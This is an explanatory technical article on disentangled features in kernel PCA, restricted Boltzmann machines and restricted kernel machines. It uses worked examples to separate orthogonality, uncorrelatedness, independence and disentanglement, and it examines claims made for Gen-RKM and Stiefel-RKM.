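# Disentangled features in kernel models and restricted Boltzmann machines, and whether they explain anything

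## What do disentangled, kernel PCA and restricted Boltzmann machine mean?

Kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA) and the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) are methods of unsupervised learning, which is machine learning that looks for structure in unlabeled data. Both describe a data point made up of many numbers, such as an image, by another, usually shorter, list of numbers. Kernel PCA comes from linear algebra and computes this list by solving an eigenvalue problem. The RBM, which comes from statistical physics, treats the list as the hidden variables of a probability distribution. Researchers often call these numbers disentangled, meaning roughly that each represents one underlying property of the data, and many also call them interpretable.

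### Factors and features

*3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) contains 480,000 computer-generated images of a coloured object in a room. Six properties determine each image: floor colour, wall colour and object colour (ten values each), the object's size (eight), its shape (four) and the orientation (fifteen). Every combination occurs exactly once. Each image has 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so storing it takes 12,288 numbers, although the values of the six properties would be enough to reproduce it.

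Factors of variation are properties, like these six, that differ between data points and helped produce the data. A latent feature is a number that a model computes for each data point to describe it. Researchers call it a hidden unit in RBMs and a component score in PCA.

Suppose a model receives only the pixels and computes six latent features. The features are disentangled if each follows a single factor, and one or a few features hold each factor. For example, one feature might change only with the floor colour and another only with the wall colour. If the first feature instead changes with both floor colour and object size, and four other features also carry traces of the floor colour, the features are entangled. An entangled code can still contain all the information, but it is harder to use. *Disentangling representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines without adversaries* (Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz,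 Cocco and Monasson, 2023) gives the example of generated faces, where a disentangled code would let someone remove the glasses by changing a few numbers, without altering the rest of the face.

### Five properties that are easy to confuse

*β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) opens with the aim of learning "an interpretable factorised representation of the independent data generative factors". This phrase combines "interpretable", "factorised" and "independent", and work on kernels adds "orthogonal" and "uncorrelated", but the five words mean different things.

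Two directions are orthogonal when they stand at right angles, so that their inner product is zero. This concerns the directions and says nothing about where the data lie. Plot floor colour on a horizontal axis and wall colour on a vertical one: the axes are orthogonal whatever the data. If every decorator matched the walls to the floor, the points would lie along the diagonal, and the two coordinates would be strongly correlated. (The word has a second use. The values of one feature over the whole dataset also form a vector, and when two such vectors each have mean zero, orthogonal and uncorrelated are the same thing.)

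Uncorrelated features have no linear relation, but they can still depend on each other in nonlinear ways. Suppose x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and y = x². The covariance of x and y is the average of x³, which is zero because the positive and negative values cancel. But x determines y completely, so the two are not independent.

Independence, where knowing one value reveals nothing about the other, still does not guarantee disentanglement. Let a and b be two independent factors, each with a standard normal distribution, and let a model compute

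u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

The cloud of points (a, b) is round, so rotating it by 45 degrees doesn't change it, and u and v are independent too. But each mixes both factors equally. Disentanglement also doesn't require independence. Almudévar and Ortega (2024) give the example of fruit in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*. Bananas are mostly yellow, so a feature that holds only a fruit's shape still carries information about its colour.

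Finally, a disentangled feature can be unreadable. Suppose we number the ten floor colours from 1 to 10 in scrambled order and use these numbers as a feature's values. The feature depends only on floor colour, and anyone who knows the numbering can recover the colour from it. But a person who increases it step by step sees the floor jump from green to red to blue with no pattern. Whether a feature is interpretable depends on the reader as well as the feature, so the feature's statistics alone cannot determine it.

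### From PCA to kernel PCA

Ordinary principal component analysis looks for the directions in which data vary most. Take M data points x₁, …, x_M of N numbers each and subtract their mean. The covariance matrix is

C = (1/M) Σⱼ xⱼxⱼᵀ,

and its entry in row p and column q is the covariance of coordinates p and q. An eigenvector of C is a direction v that the matrix stretches without turning, Cv = λv, and the eigenvalue λ equals the variance of the data along v. PCA ranks the eigenvectors by eigenvalue and keeps the first few. The component score of a point x is the inner product v·x.

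The eigenvectors are orthogonal because C is symmetric, and the scores are uncorrelated because the covariance of the scores along v and v′ is vᵀCv′ = λ′(v·v′) = 0. PCA therefore guarantees the two weakest of the five properties. If the data are normally distributed, the scores are also independent, but no step of PCA uses the factors of variation.

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) point out another limit of PCA in *Representation Learning*. Its features are linear functions of the input, and stacking linear functions yields only more linear functions. But pixels, for example, do not depend linearly on the orientation of an object. In *Nonlinear Component Analysis as a Kernel Eigenvalue Problem*, Schölkopf, Smola and Müller (1998) map each point x to φ(x) in a larger feature space, where the coordinates may be products of pixels, for instance, and carry out PCA there.

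For images of 16 by 16 pixels and products of five pixels, the feature space has about 10¹⁰ dimensions, which makes computing φ(x) directly impractical. A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures the similarity of two points. It equals the inner product φ(x)·φ(y) but can be calculated without computing φ. For points with two coordinates, k(x, y) = (x·y)² is the inner product of (x₁², x₂², √2x₁x₂) and (y₁², y₂², √2y₁y₂). Another common choice, the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), falls from 1 towards 0 as the points move apart.

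The algorithm then rests on one observation. Any eigenvector V of the covariance in feature space with a non-zero eigenvalue is a weighted sum of the mapped data points, V = Σᵢ αᵢφ(xᵢ). Substituting this sum into the eigenvalue equation leaves nothing but inner products, and the kernel supplies those. The steps are:

1. Compute the kernel matrix K, with entries Kᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ). It has M rows and M columns, however large the feature space.
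2. Centre it, which has the effect of subtracting the mean in feature space: K′ = K − UK − KU + UKU, where every entry of the M × M matrix U is 1/M.
3. Solve K′α = Mλα, and scale each solution α so that its V has length one.
4. For a new point x, compute the score Σᵢ αᵢk′(xᵢ, x), where k′ is the kernel after the same centring.

A kernel PCA feature is a weighted sum of similarities to the training points. PCA's guarantees still hold, but in the feature space, where the directions are orthogonal and the scores are uncorrelated. Kernel PCA can also have as many components as there are data points, whereas ordinary PCA has at most as many as there are input coordinates.

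Schölkopf and colleagues tried kernel PCA on two toy datasets. On a noisy version of the parabola y = x², the first component varied steadily along the curve, which is the factor one would want to recover, and with a kernel of degree 2 the third seemed to pick up the noise. On three round clusters with a Gaussian kernel, the first two components separated the clusters, the next three cut each cluster in half, and the three after that halved them again at right angles to the first cuts. The obvious factor, which cluster a point belongs to, took up two components, and the rest divided the plane in ways that match no factor.

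They also tested the components as inputs to a linear classifier of handwritten digits from US mail. The lowest error rate was 4.0 per cent, using 2,048 components of a degree-5 kernel, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best result with ordinary PCA. This is good evidence that the components help to tell digits apart, but it isn't evidence for or against disentanglement.

In ordinary PCA of images, an eigenvector is a list of pixel values, so it can be displayed as a picture. In kernel PCA, the eigenvector is in the feature space and may have no pre-image, meaning no data point that φ maps to it. The mapped training points can span up to M dimensions, and when M exceeds the number of input coordinates, an exact pre-image is unlikely. If none exists, the eigenvector can only be displayed approximately.

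### The restricted Boltzmann machine

An RBM has a layer of visible units v₁, …, v_N, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units h₁, …, h_M, which serve as latent features. (M now counts hidden units.) In the basic version every unit is 0 or 1, so each visible unit can represent one pixel of a black-and-white image. Each visible unit vᵢ has a connection of weight wᵢⱼ to each hidden unit hⱼ. "Restricted" means that units in the same layer have no connections to each other.

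The model assigns every joint configuration an energy,

E(v, h) = −Σᵢ gᵢvᵢ − Σⱼ θⱼhⱼ − Σⱼ Iⱼ(v)hⱼ, with Iⱼ(v) = Σᵢ wᵢⱼvᵢ,

and a probability, P(v, h) = exp(−E(v, h))/Z. Low energy means high probability. The constants gᵢ and θⱼ make single units more or less inclined to be on, and Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all configurations, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Iⱼ(v) is the input to hidden unit j, the total of its weights to the pixels that are on.

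Given an image, hidden unit j is on with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θⱼ − Iⱼ(v))). For example, a unit with θ = −1 and a weight of 2 to each of two pixels and 0 to the rest works as a soft detector for that pair. It is on 27 per cent of the time when both pixels are dark, 73 per cent when one is lit, and 95 per cent when both are lit.

Hidden units have no connections to one another, so they are independent once the image is fixed, and the pixels are likewise independent once the hidden units are fixed. This makes it simple to sample images by Gibbs sampling, which starts from any image, draws every hidden unit at random with its probability given that image, draws every pixel given those hidden units, and repeats. If it runs long enough, the images it produces follow the model's distribution. The hidden units are independent only for a fixed image, so across a dataset, two with similar weights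 will switch on together.

Training adjusts the weights and constants to raise the likelihood, which is the average of log P(v) over the data. P(v) is the sum of P(v, h) over all hidden configurations. The gradient for a weight wᵢⱼ is the average of vᵢhⱼ with the data on the visible units, minus its average when the model runs freely. The second average takes too much computation to calculate exactly for large machines. *The unbearable lightness of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Di Sarra, Bravi and Roudi, 2025) explains that it is usually estimated by sampling, with contrastive divergence or a variant of it. The sampling may not converge, and then a machine with a high likelihood can still generate poor samples.

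With enough hidden units, an RBM can approximate any distribution over binary data. But the likelihood depends on the hidden units only through a sum over all their states, so giving each factor its own unit does not in itself increase the likelihood. The restricted kernel machine connects the two families of model by rewriting kernel PCA as an energy similar to the one above. *Unsupervised learning of disentangled representations in deep restricted kernel machines* (Tonin, Patrinos and Suykens, 2020) extends this model.

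### Autoencoders and the β-VAE

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder turns a data point into a short code, which is the list of latent features, and its decoder turns the code back into a data point. Training reduces the reconstruction error. Bengio and colleagues note that when the encoder and decoder are linear, the result is essentially PCA. Nonlinear autoencoders can capture much more, but training them is a hard optimisation problem whose outcome can depend on the starting point, whereas kernel PCA only needs an eigenvalue solver.

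A variational autoencoder (VAE) replaces the single code by a probability distribution over codes and, as Hoffman, Riquelme and Johnson (2017), in *The Beta VAE's Implicit Prior*, describe, penalises that distribution for straying from one chosen in advance, usually a standard normal distribution p(z). The β-VAE multiplies the penalty by a number β. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β·KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

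where the first term rewards faithful reconstruction, q(z|x) is the distribution of codes for the data point x, and KL measures how far it lies from p(z). Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE. *β-VAE* ties disentanglement to values above 1, which narrow the channel between encoder and decoder. The price, according to *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), is worse reconstruction. The coordinates of p(z) are independent, so the penalty favours independence. As u and v showed, that falls short of disentanglement: a rotated code fits a round normal distribution just as well.

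### Competing definitions

Disentanglement has no agreed definition. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) pointed this out when they proposed one in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, and six years later Almudévar and Ortega still found "no widely agreed-upon definition".

Most accounts of disentangling go back to Bengio and colleagues, who contrasted it with invariance. An invariant feature discards whatever doesn't matter for the task, such as the lighting in a photograph. Since nobody knows in advance which tasks will come up, they preferred to separate as many factors as possible and discard as little information as practical. Later authors turned this aim into a test, usually that a change in one feature should correspond to a change in one factor. Others require the reverse, that a change in one factor should change only one feature. A code that stores the floor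 colour in two separate features passes the first test but fails the second.

In 2018 two groups independently split disentanglement into three properties, now often called modularity (each feature holds at most one factor), compactness (a single feature holds each factor) and explicitness (the factors can be recovered from the code). Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, used small counterexamples to show that no single property is enough. A code that is the same for every image is perfectly modular but useless. A rotation of the factors is explicit, because it loses no information, but it entangles them all. A code in which every feature contains a copy of all the factors is compact but not modular. They also proved that a modular and explicit code always lets each factor be recovered from its own feature, and concluded that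 these are the two properties to require.

Higgins, Amos and colleagues defined disentanglement using changes in the world instead of a list of factors. In their example, an object moves horizontally or vertically on a grid, reappearing at the opposite side when it crosses an edge, and its colour steps around a circle of hues. These changes form a group, a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, and the group splits into subgroups of horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes. If w is a state of the world, f(w) is its code and g is a transformation, the definition requires that f(g·w) = g·f(w), so changing the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then changing the code. It also requires that the code space splits into parts, with each subgroup changing only its own part.

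A part may have several dimensions. Hue, for example, is circular, so two numbers represent it more naturally than one. Some factors that seem separate cannot be separated. Rotations in three dimensions cannot be split by axis, because turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then about another gives a different result from doing the turns in the opposite order.

The definition's weak point is that someone has to choose the split. Suppose there are as many hues c as horizontal positions x. Then "move right and advance the hue" and "advance the hue" generate the same group as "move right" and "advance the hue". The code (x, c − x) is disentangled with respect to this mixed split, though few people would have a use for "hue minus position". The paper acknowledges that mixed splits exist, calls them "not natural", and leaves the search for natural ones to later work.

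The rotated pair u and v is disentangled under some definitions but not others. It fails the one-feature-one-factor reading of Bengio and colleagues, and it fails the criterion in *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026), where each learned feature may depend on only one true factor, up to reordering and a smooth, invertible rescaling. It passes the symmetry-based definition, which does not require the parts to line up with the coordinate axes. It also passes the definition in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024), which requires only that the code represent the factors along orthogonal directions, on the ground that single neurons are not special. This looser standard may well be enough for a program that can take any combination of features as input, but a person who inspects kernel PCA components or hidden units one at a time needs the stricter one.

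The definition needs another change when factors depend on each other, as the shape and colour of fruit do. Almudévar and Ortega require that once a feature's own factor is known, the feature gives no additional information about the other factors or about irrelevant influences such as shadows. For example, among bananas, a shape feature should give no further information about colour. Checking this requires a list of the true factors, which the 3D Shapes dataset includes but a folder of photographs lacks. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that the strict formulation often applies only to toy datasets whose factors are known beforehand.

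### Describing data and explaining a model

All of these definitions compare features with data, and a feature that describes data well may explain nothing about a given model. For example, a classifier might sort the 3D Shapes images by object shape, while a kernel PCA component computed from the same images follows the wall colour exactly. The component correctly describes the images, but it helps explain the classifier only if the classifier uses wall colour. This can be tested by changing the wall colour and seeing whether the classifier's answer changes. An explanation is faithful when it names what produced the output, which this kind of intervention can show.

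In the digit experiment of Schölkopf and colleagues, the classifier's decisions depended on the components because it had no other input. But the experiment measured error rates, not whether any of the 2,048 components corresponded to something a person could name. Tonin and colleagues list explainability among the benefits of disentangled features. A feature provides that benefit only if it matches a factor that people recognise and the model's output depends on it.

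## How does a restricted kernel machine give kernel PCA hidden units?

The original kernel PCA has eigenvectors and component scores, but no hidden units or energy. In *Deep Restricted Kernel Machines Using Conjugate Feature Duality*, Suykens (2017) rewrote it with hidden units and an energy to find common ground between kernel methods and deep learning. The restricted kernel machine (RKM) is named by analogy with the RBM, whose hidden units also have no connections to one another.

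### Kernel PCA as a least-squares problem

Take n data points x₁, …, xₙ and a feature map φ, centred so that the mapped points average to zero. To extract s features, collect s directions in feature space as the columns of a matrix W. The scores of the point xᵢ along these directions form a list eᵢ = Wᵀφ(xᵢ). The least-squares form of kernel PCA looks for the W that minimises

J = (η/2) Tr(WᵀW) − (1/2λ) Σᵢ eᵢᵀeᵢ,

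where η and λ are positive constants and Tr(WᵀW) is the sum of the squares of all entries of W. In ordinary least squares the eᵢ would be errors, which one wants to keep small. Here they carry a minus sign, so J falls as the scores spread out, and the first term charges a price for achieving this simply by making W larger.

"Minimises" is a loose word here. Suppose the points are −1, 0 and 1 on a line, with φ(x) = x, one feature and η = 1. W is then a single number w, the scores are −w, 0 and w, and J = w²/2 − w²/λ. If λ is above 2, the minimum is at w = 0, which extracts no feature. If λ is below 2, J falls without limit as w grows. A non-zero w makes the derivative of J zero only when λ = 2, which is the top eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. Suykens therefore chooses λ to equal an eigenvalue.

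### From scores to hidden units

The hidden units come in through an inequality. For any two lists e and h of s numbers,

eᵀe/(2λ) + λhᵀh/2 ≥ eᵀh,

because the left side minus the right side equals ½‖e/√λ − √λh‖², which cannot be negative. The two sides are equal when h = e/λ. With λ = 2 and e = 3, for example, h = 1 gives 3.25 against 3, while h = 1.5 gives 4.5 on both sides.

Suykens gives every data point its own list hᵢ and uses the inequality to replace each −eᵢᵀeᵢ/(2λ) in J by −eᵢᵀhᵢ + λhᵢᵀhᵢ/2, which is at least as large. Writing eᵢ out again as Wᵀφ(xᵢ) gives the RKM energy,

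J̄ = −Σᵢ φ(xᵢ)ᵀWhᵢ + (λ/2) Σᵢ hᵢᵀhᵢ + (η/2) Tr(WᵀW).

The mapped data points φ(xᵢ) are the visible units and the lists hᵢ are the hidden units. Setting the derivatives of J̄ with respect to hᵢ and W to zero gives

Wᵀφ(xᵢ) = λhᵢ and W = (1/η) Σᵢ φ(xᵢ)hᵢᵀ.

The equation for hᵢ says that hᵢ = eᵢ/λ, which is exactly where J̄ and J are equal, so the rewriting loses nothing. The equation for W makes each direction a weighted sum of mapped data points, as in the original kernel PCA. Substituting it into the other equation gives

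(1/η) KHᵀ = HᵀΛ.

K is the kernel matrix, H has one column per data point and one row per feature, and Λ is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. Each row of H is an eigenvector of K, so this is the same eigenvalue problem as in kernel PCA.

The derivation has a small gap, because a single λ would force all s features to share one eigenvalue. *Generative Restricted Kernel Machines* (Pandey, Schreurs and Suykens, 2020) avoids this by using a matrix Λ in the energy, which gives each feature its own λ from the start.

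### Features for new points

A new point x has no column in H. Suykens extends the relation h = e/λ to such points, which for a single feature gives

h(x) = (1/ηλ) Σⱼ hⱼk(xⱼ, x).

This is the weighted sum of similarities from the original kernel PCA, with the training points' own features as the weights.

For the points −1, 0 and 1 with the linear kernel k(x, y) = xy, the rows of K are (1, 0, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 1). The top eigenvalue is 2 and its unit eigenvector is (−1, 0, 1)/√2, so the three points have the features −0.707, 0 and 0.707. A new point at 0.5 has similarities −0.5, 0 and 0.5 to them. The sum of these similarities weighted by the features is 0.707, and dividing by the eigenvalue gives 0.354, halfway between the features of 0 and 1.

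Ordinary PCA would give the new point a score of 0.5. The RKM feature is this score divided by √2, the square root of the eigenvalue. When η = 1 and the rows of H have length one, every component's feature is its PCA score divided by the square root of its own eigenvalue. (The length is a convention, since doubling both H and W also solves the equations.) As a result, all the hidden features have the same spread over the training data, even those for components that account for almost none of the variation. Only the eigenvalues show how much each component accounts for.

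The same feature can also be computed from W, as Wᵀφ(x)/λ. In the example, W = √2, which again gives √2 × 0.5/2 ≈ 0.354. Suykens recommends using W when there are many data points with few coordinates, and the kernel when there are few points with many coordinates. *Duality in Multi-View Restricted Kernel Machines* (Achten, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) shows that the two formulations become fully equivalent once W is suitably rescaled.

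### What a Gaussian kernel changes

With the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2), the steps are the same, but the three points yield two features instead of one. After centring, the non-zero eigenvalues are 0.865 and 0.236. The first feature is (−1, 0, 1)/√2, as before. The second is (1, −2, 1)/√6, which separates the middle point from the two ends. These features are uncorrelated, but the second is a function of the first, much as x² is a function of x. The points differ only in their position on the line, which is now represented by two features.

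The two kernels also give new points different values. With the Gaussian kernel, a point at 0.5 gets 0.456 on the first feature. A point at 10 resembles none of the training points, so it gets practically zero, the same as the point at 0, whereas the linear kernel would give it 7.07. *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation* (2026) describes this trade-off on three-dimensional data arranged concentrically, where the Gaussian kernel brings out local structure and ordinary PCA reproduces the global layout more faithfully. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), the feature space may "unfold" curved structure that linear PCA cannot detect.

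The rows of H are orthogonal, but they are uncorrelated only if they also average to zero, which is why the kernel needs centring. For example, with the points (2, 0) and (0, 1) and an uncentred linear kernel, K has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The features over the two points are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal but perfectly negatively correlated. In the least-squares form, Suykens obtains the centring from a constant added to the scores. The RKM derivation leaves this constant out, so the user has to centre the kernel separately.

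### Comparison with the RBM

The two models line up as follows.

| | RBM | RKM for kernel PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Term linking the layers | −vᵀWh | −φ(v)ᵀWh |
| Other terms | a constant for each unit, −gᵀv − θᵀh | squares of the hidden units and of the weights |
| Units | 0 or 1, drawn at random | real numbers, computed exactly |
| Use of the energy | defines probabilities, exp(−E)/Z | its stationary points give the features |
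| Training | gradient steps estimated by sampling | one eigenvalue problem |
| Hidden units across the data | may be correlated | uncorrelated, if the kernel is centred |

In both models, the term that links the layers is bilinear, meaning it is linear in the (mapped) visible units when the hidden units are fixed, and vice versa. Each model also uses the same weights in both directions. An RBM draws hidden units given pixels and then pixels given hidden units, both through W. *Generative Kernel PCA* (Schreurs and Suykens, 2018) gave the RKM a comparable way to get from hidden units back to mapped visible units. It fixed h, added the term ½φ(v)ᵀφ(v) to the energy, and set the derivative with respect to φ(v) to zero, which gives φ(v) = Wh.

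Suykens points out another resemblance in the equation for W. RBM training ends when the average of vhᵀ over the data matches its average over samples from the model. In the RKM, the sum of φ(xᵢ)hᵢᵀ over the data must equal ηW. This term comes from the penalty on large weights and replaces the model average, so the RKM needs no sampling.

But the resemblance stops where probability begins. Schreurs and Suykens call their combined energy, which covers both training and generation, a "non-probabilistic variant" of the RBM energy. After training, when W no longer changes, its remaining terms add up (with η = 1 and rows of H of length one) to

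½‖φ(v) − Wh‖²,

which is half the squared reconstruction error of PCA. In the three-point example this is ½(v − √2h)². It is zero everywhere on the line v = √2h, so exp(−energy) equals 1 along an infinite line and the normalising constant Z would be infinite. Pandey and colleagues write that the eigenvalue decomposition "plays the role of normalization", but it does not turn these energies into probabilities.

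The energy also doesn't rank the features. Suykens notes that every solution of the eigenvalue problem has J̄ = 0, so a component that captures noise has the same energy as the first principal component. The user ranks the components by eigenvalue instead. In an RBM, by contrast, differences in energy determine which images are likely.

The name "hidden unit" can also mislead. Suykens applies the same inequality to least-squares regression, where a data point's hidden unit is its prediction error divided by λ. This quantity is useful, but it isn't a factor of variation. The inequality can attach hidden units to any sum of squares, whatever the squared quantities mean.

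Kernel PCA can be made probabilistic with further assumptions. *A Dual Formulation for Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis* (De Plaen and Suykens, 2023) models a mapped data point as Wh plus a mean plus random noise, with h drawn from a standard normal distribution. Some kernels have infinite-dimensional feature spaces, where such a distribution cannot be properly defined, so the paper restricts the model to the space that the training points span. The maximum-likelihood solution uses the leading eigenvectors of kernel PCA, but the axes of the hidden space remain arbitrary because any rotation of the hidden features fits equally well. The RKM picks out one set of axes only because it requires Λ to be diagonal.

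For kernel PCA alone, the RKM resembles the RBM mostly in notation. The RKM computes the same features as kernel PCA, up to scale, so they reveal nothing more about the factors of variation.

### Several views with one set of hidden features

The energy form is more useful for combining models, because energies can simply be added. Pandey and colleagues use this in their generative restricted kernel machine, or Gen-RKM, which learns from several views of the same data, such as an image and its caption, or photographs of an object from two angles. For views xᵢ and yᵢ with feature maps φ₁ and φ₂, the energy is

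Σᵢ [−φ₁(xᵢ)ᵀUhᵢ − φ₂(yᵢ)ᵀVhᵢ + ½hᵢᵀΛhᵢ] + (η₁/2) Tr(UᵀU) + (η₂/2) Tr(VᵀV).

Each view has its own weights, U or V, but both views share the hidden features hᵢ. The same steps as before lead to

(K₁/η₁ + K₂/η₂)Hᵀ = HᵀΛ,

where K₁ and K₂ are the kernel matrices of the two views. Further views add further matrices to the sum. Two data points count as similar if they are similar in either view, and the constants η₁ and η₂ set how much each view matters.

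The points −1, 0 and 1 again show the effect. Their second view is the labels A, B and A, with a kernel that is 1 for equal labels and 0 otherwise, and η₁ = η₂ = 1. After centring, the summed matrix has eigenvalue 2 with feature (−1, 0, 1)/√2, which follows position, and eigenvalue 4/3 with feature (1, −2, 1)/√6, which follows the label. Halving η₂ doubles the weight of the labels, which raises the label feature's eigenvalue to 8/3 and puts that feature first.

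The features separate position from label this cleanly because the two are uncorrelated here. If the labels were A, A and B, they would correlate with position, and the first feature would be (−0.61, −0.17, 0.78). This lies between the position pattern, (−0.71, 0, 0.71), and the label pattern, (−0.41, −0.41, 0.82).

To generate data, one chooses a hidden vector h* and computes Uh* and Vh*, the positions of the new data point in the two feature spaces. Since both come from the same h*, the model produces a matching pair, such as an image with its label. One then has to convert the position in feature space back into an image, usually by an approximation. Pandey and colleagues list three ways to choose h*. The features of a training point give a reconstruction of that point, a randomly drawn vector gives a new example, and a vector set by hand lets the user explore what a feature does.

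The RKM has no distribution to draw random samples from, so the user fits one to the hidden features after training. Schreurs and Suykens used a normal distribution, while Pandey and colleagues used a mixture of several normal distributions, which suits data that fall into clusters.

One experiment used three views of ten classes from the Sketchy dataset, which pairs photographs with hand-drawn sketches. The views were the photograph, the sketch and the class label. The classes lay further apart in a plot of the hidden features when the model learned from the views jointly. Some of that separation was to be expected, since the labels were among the views.

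Later work has used the framework mainly for prediction. Pandey, De Meulemeester and colleagues (2023) used the multi-view version to derive a method for forecasting time series, again trained by solving an eigenvalue problem. In *TRKM*, Quadir and Tanveer (2025) built a variant for classification and regression and tested it on 36 datasets. As with the digit classifier, success at these tasks is not evidence of disentanglement.

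### "Disentangled" and "uncorrelated"

Pandey and colleagues use "Disentangled Feature Learning" in their title but "uncorrelated feature learning" in their abstract. In the introduction, they explain that the hidden features are uncorrelated because the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix are orthogonal, and that this "resembles a disentangled representation". They add that many researchers consider statistical independence a good starting point. The eigenvalue problem guarantees that the features are uncorrelated but not that they are independent, as the Gaussian features of the three points showed.

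One of their examples shows how loosely the word "disentanglement" can be used. They applied a Gaussian kernel to three round clusters. The first two components captured differences between clusters, and each of the next three captured variation within a single cluster. They describe this as disentanglement of the three classes, although the most obvious factor, cluster membership, is spread over two components, as in the cluster experiment of Schölkopf and colleagues.

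Tonin and colleagues write that kernel PCA does not deal with disentanglement, but they credit Gen-RKM, which uses a single level of kernel PCA, with producing disentangled representations in experiments. The two statements are compatible if the feature map makes the difference. Pandey and colleagues argue that standard PCA does not disentangle images well, but kernel PCA can if the kernel is well designed. For most of their image experiments, they trained a neural network as the feature map. On this account, the disentangling has to come from the feature map, because the eigenvalue problem only finds uncorrelated directions in the space the map provides.

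## How are kernel models trained to separate factors?

Gen-RKM relies on its feature map for any disentangling. Two later methods change the training with the stated aim of disentanglement. Stiefel-RKM trains a neural feature map together with the directions that kernel PCA extracts from it. Constr-DRKM stacks several layers of kernel PCA and trains them jointly. Both impose orthogonality as a constraint during training instead of getting it from an eigenvalue solver.

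### Stiefel-RKM: an autoencoder with kernel PCA inside

In *Disentangled Representation Learning and Generation with Manifold Optimization*, Pandey, Schreurs and colleagues (2022) build Stiefel-RKM from an autoencoder and a matrix U. The autoencoder has an encoder φ, which maps an input x to a code of ℓ numbers, and a decoder ψ. U has ℓ rows and m columns u₁, …, u_m, which have length one and are perpendicular to each other. For the 3D Shapes images, ℓ is 50 and m is 6. The model projects each code onto the m-dimensional subspace spanned by these columns, then decodes the result, UUᵀφ(x). The latent features are the m coordinates within the subspace, Uᵀφ(x).

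The model is named after the Stiefel manifold, the set of matrices with orthonormal columns. According to *Recursive Gradient Retraction Methods for Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization on Stiefel Manifolds* (2026), optimisation over this set is also used to keep the weight matrices of deep networks orthogonal, which reduces redundancy among their features.

Training minimises the sum of two errors,

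(1/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − ψ(UUᵀφ(xᵢ))‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − UUᵀφ(xᵢ)‖².

The first is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The second is the average squared distance between the codes and the subspace. If the codes average to zero, the second equals the reconstruction error of kernel PCA with the kernel k(x, y) = φ(x)ᵀφ(y).

Suppose that ℓ = 2 and m = 1, that two images have the codes (3, 1) and (−3, −1), and that U is the horizontal direction (1, 0). The projection discards the second coordinate, so the PCA error is 1. Training can reduce this error by turning U towards (3, 1) or by changing the encoder so that the codes move onto the horizontal axis. An encoder that mapped every image to zero would also reduce the PCA error to zero, but the decoder would then produce the same output for every image, and the reconstruction error would be large.

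The objective depends on U only through the product UUᵀ, which stays the same when the columns of U rotate within their subspace. Training therefore determines the subspace but not the axes. A final step sets the axes by rotating the columns so that UᵀCU is diagonal, where C is the covariance matrix of the codes. This makes the features uncorrelated and ranks them by variance. If the variances all differ, the axes are unique up to sign. The rotation doesn't change the decoder's input, so the reconstructions stay the same.

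### Orthogonal changes in the image

So far, this is kernel PCA with a trained kernel. Pandey and colleagues add a conjecture about the decoder, that disentanglement can be formalised as a match between the principal directions in the code space and orthogonal changes in the image. A small step of size t from a code y along u_k changes the decoded image by about tΔ_k, where Δ_k is a list of numbers, one for each pixel value. The conjecture requires Δ_k·Δ_l = 0 for any two different directions, so the m × m matrix G with entries Δ_k·Δ_l should be diagonal.

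In their example, one direction changes the colour of the floor and another changes the colour of the main object. The floor and the object occupy different pixels, so wherever one list has a non-zero entry the other has a zero, and the inner product is zero. They admit that a change in the object's shape is "less obviously interpreted". Turning a cube into a ball alters the pixels along the object's outline, and so does making the object larger. These two changes are orthogonal only if the products of their entries sum to zero over the shared pixels.

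To encourage orthogonal changes, they add noise to the codes. Let y = UUᵀφ(x) be the projected code of an image, and let ε be a list of m independent standard normal numbers. Moving the code to y + σUε changes the decoded image by about σ Σ_k ε_kΔ_k. In the average squared length of this change, the cross terms vanish because the ε_k are independent, which leaves

σ² Σ_k ‖Δ_k‖² = σ² Tr(G).

The simplest way to use the noise is to compare the noisy reconstruction with the original image. But this adds another term of order σ², the product of the reconstruction error and the decoder's curvature, whose effect is hard to determine. The "split" loss avoids it by comparing the noisy reconstruction with the clean one:

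‖x − ψ(y)‖² + E‖ψ(y) − ψ(y + σUε)‖².

Up to terms of order σ³, the second part is now the trace. In the experiments σ is 0.001, so the trace has a weight of one millionth. Its influence also depends on the scale of the codes, because the decoder must have large derivatives if the codes are small.

The argument that the trace favours a diagonal G uses a standard result. For a symmetric matrix M, the trace of UᵀMU is smallest when the columns of U are the eigenvectors of M with the smallest eigenvalues, and these columns also make UᵀMU diagonal. The PCA error similarly picks out the eigenvectors of C. Pandey and colleagues therefore expect the combined training to produce a U that makes both matrices diagonal.

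This argument has a gap, which the paper's own remarks on the result point to. Rotating the columns of a minimising U gives another minimum, where G need not be diagonal. Suppose a decoder has two output pixels, with Δ₁ = (1, 0) and Δ₂ = (0, 2). G is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, so its trace is 5. Rotating the two directions by 45 degrees gives (1, 2)/√2 and (1, −2)/√2. Both diagonal entries of G are now 2.5 and the off-diagonal entries are −1.5, but the trace is still 5. The trace term is lower when the decoder's output changes less as the code moves within the subspace, but it does not depend on whether the changes along different directions are orthogonal. Only measuring G can therefore show whether it is close to diagonal.

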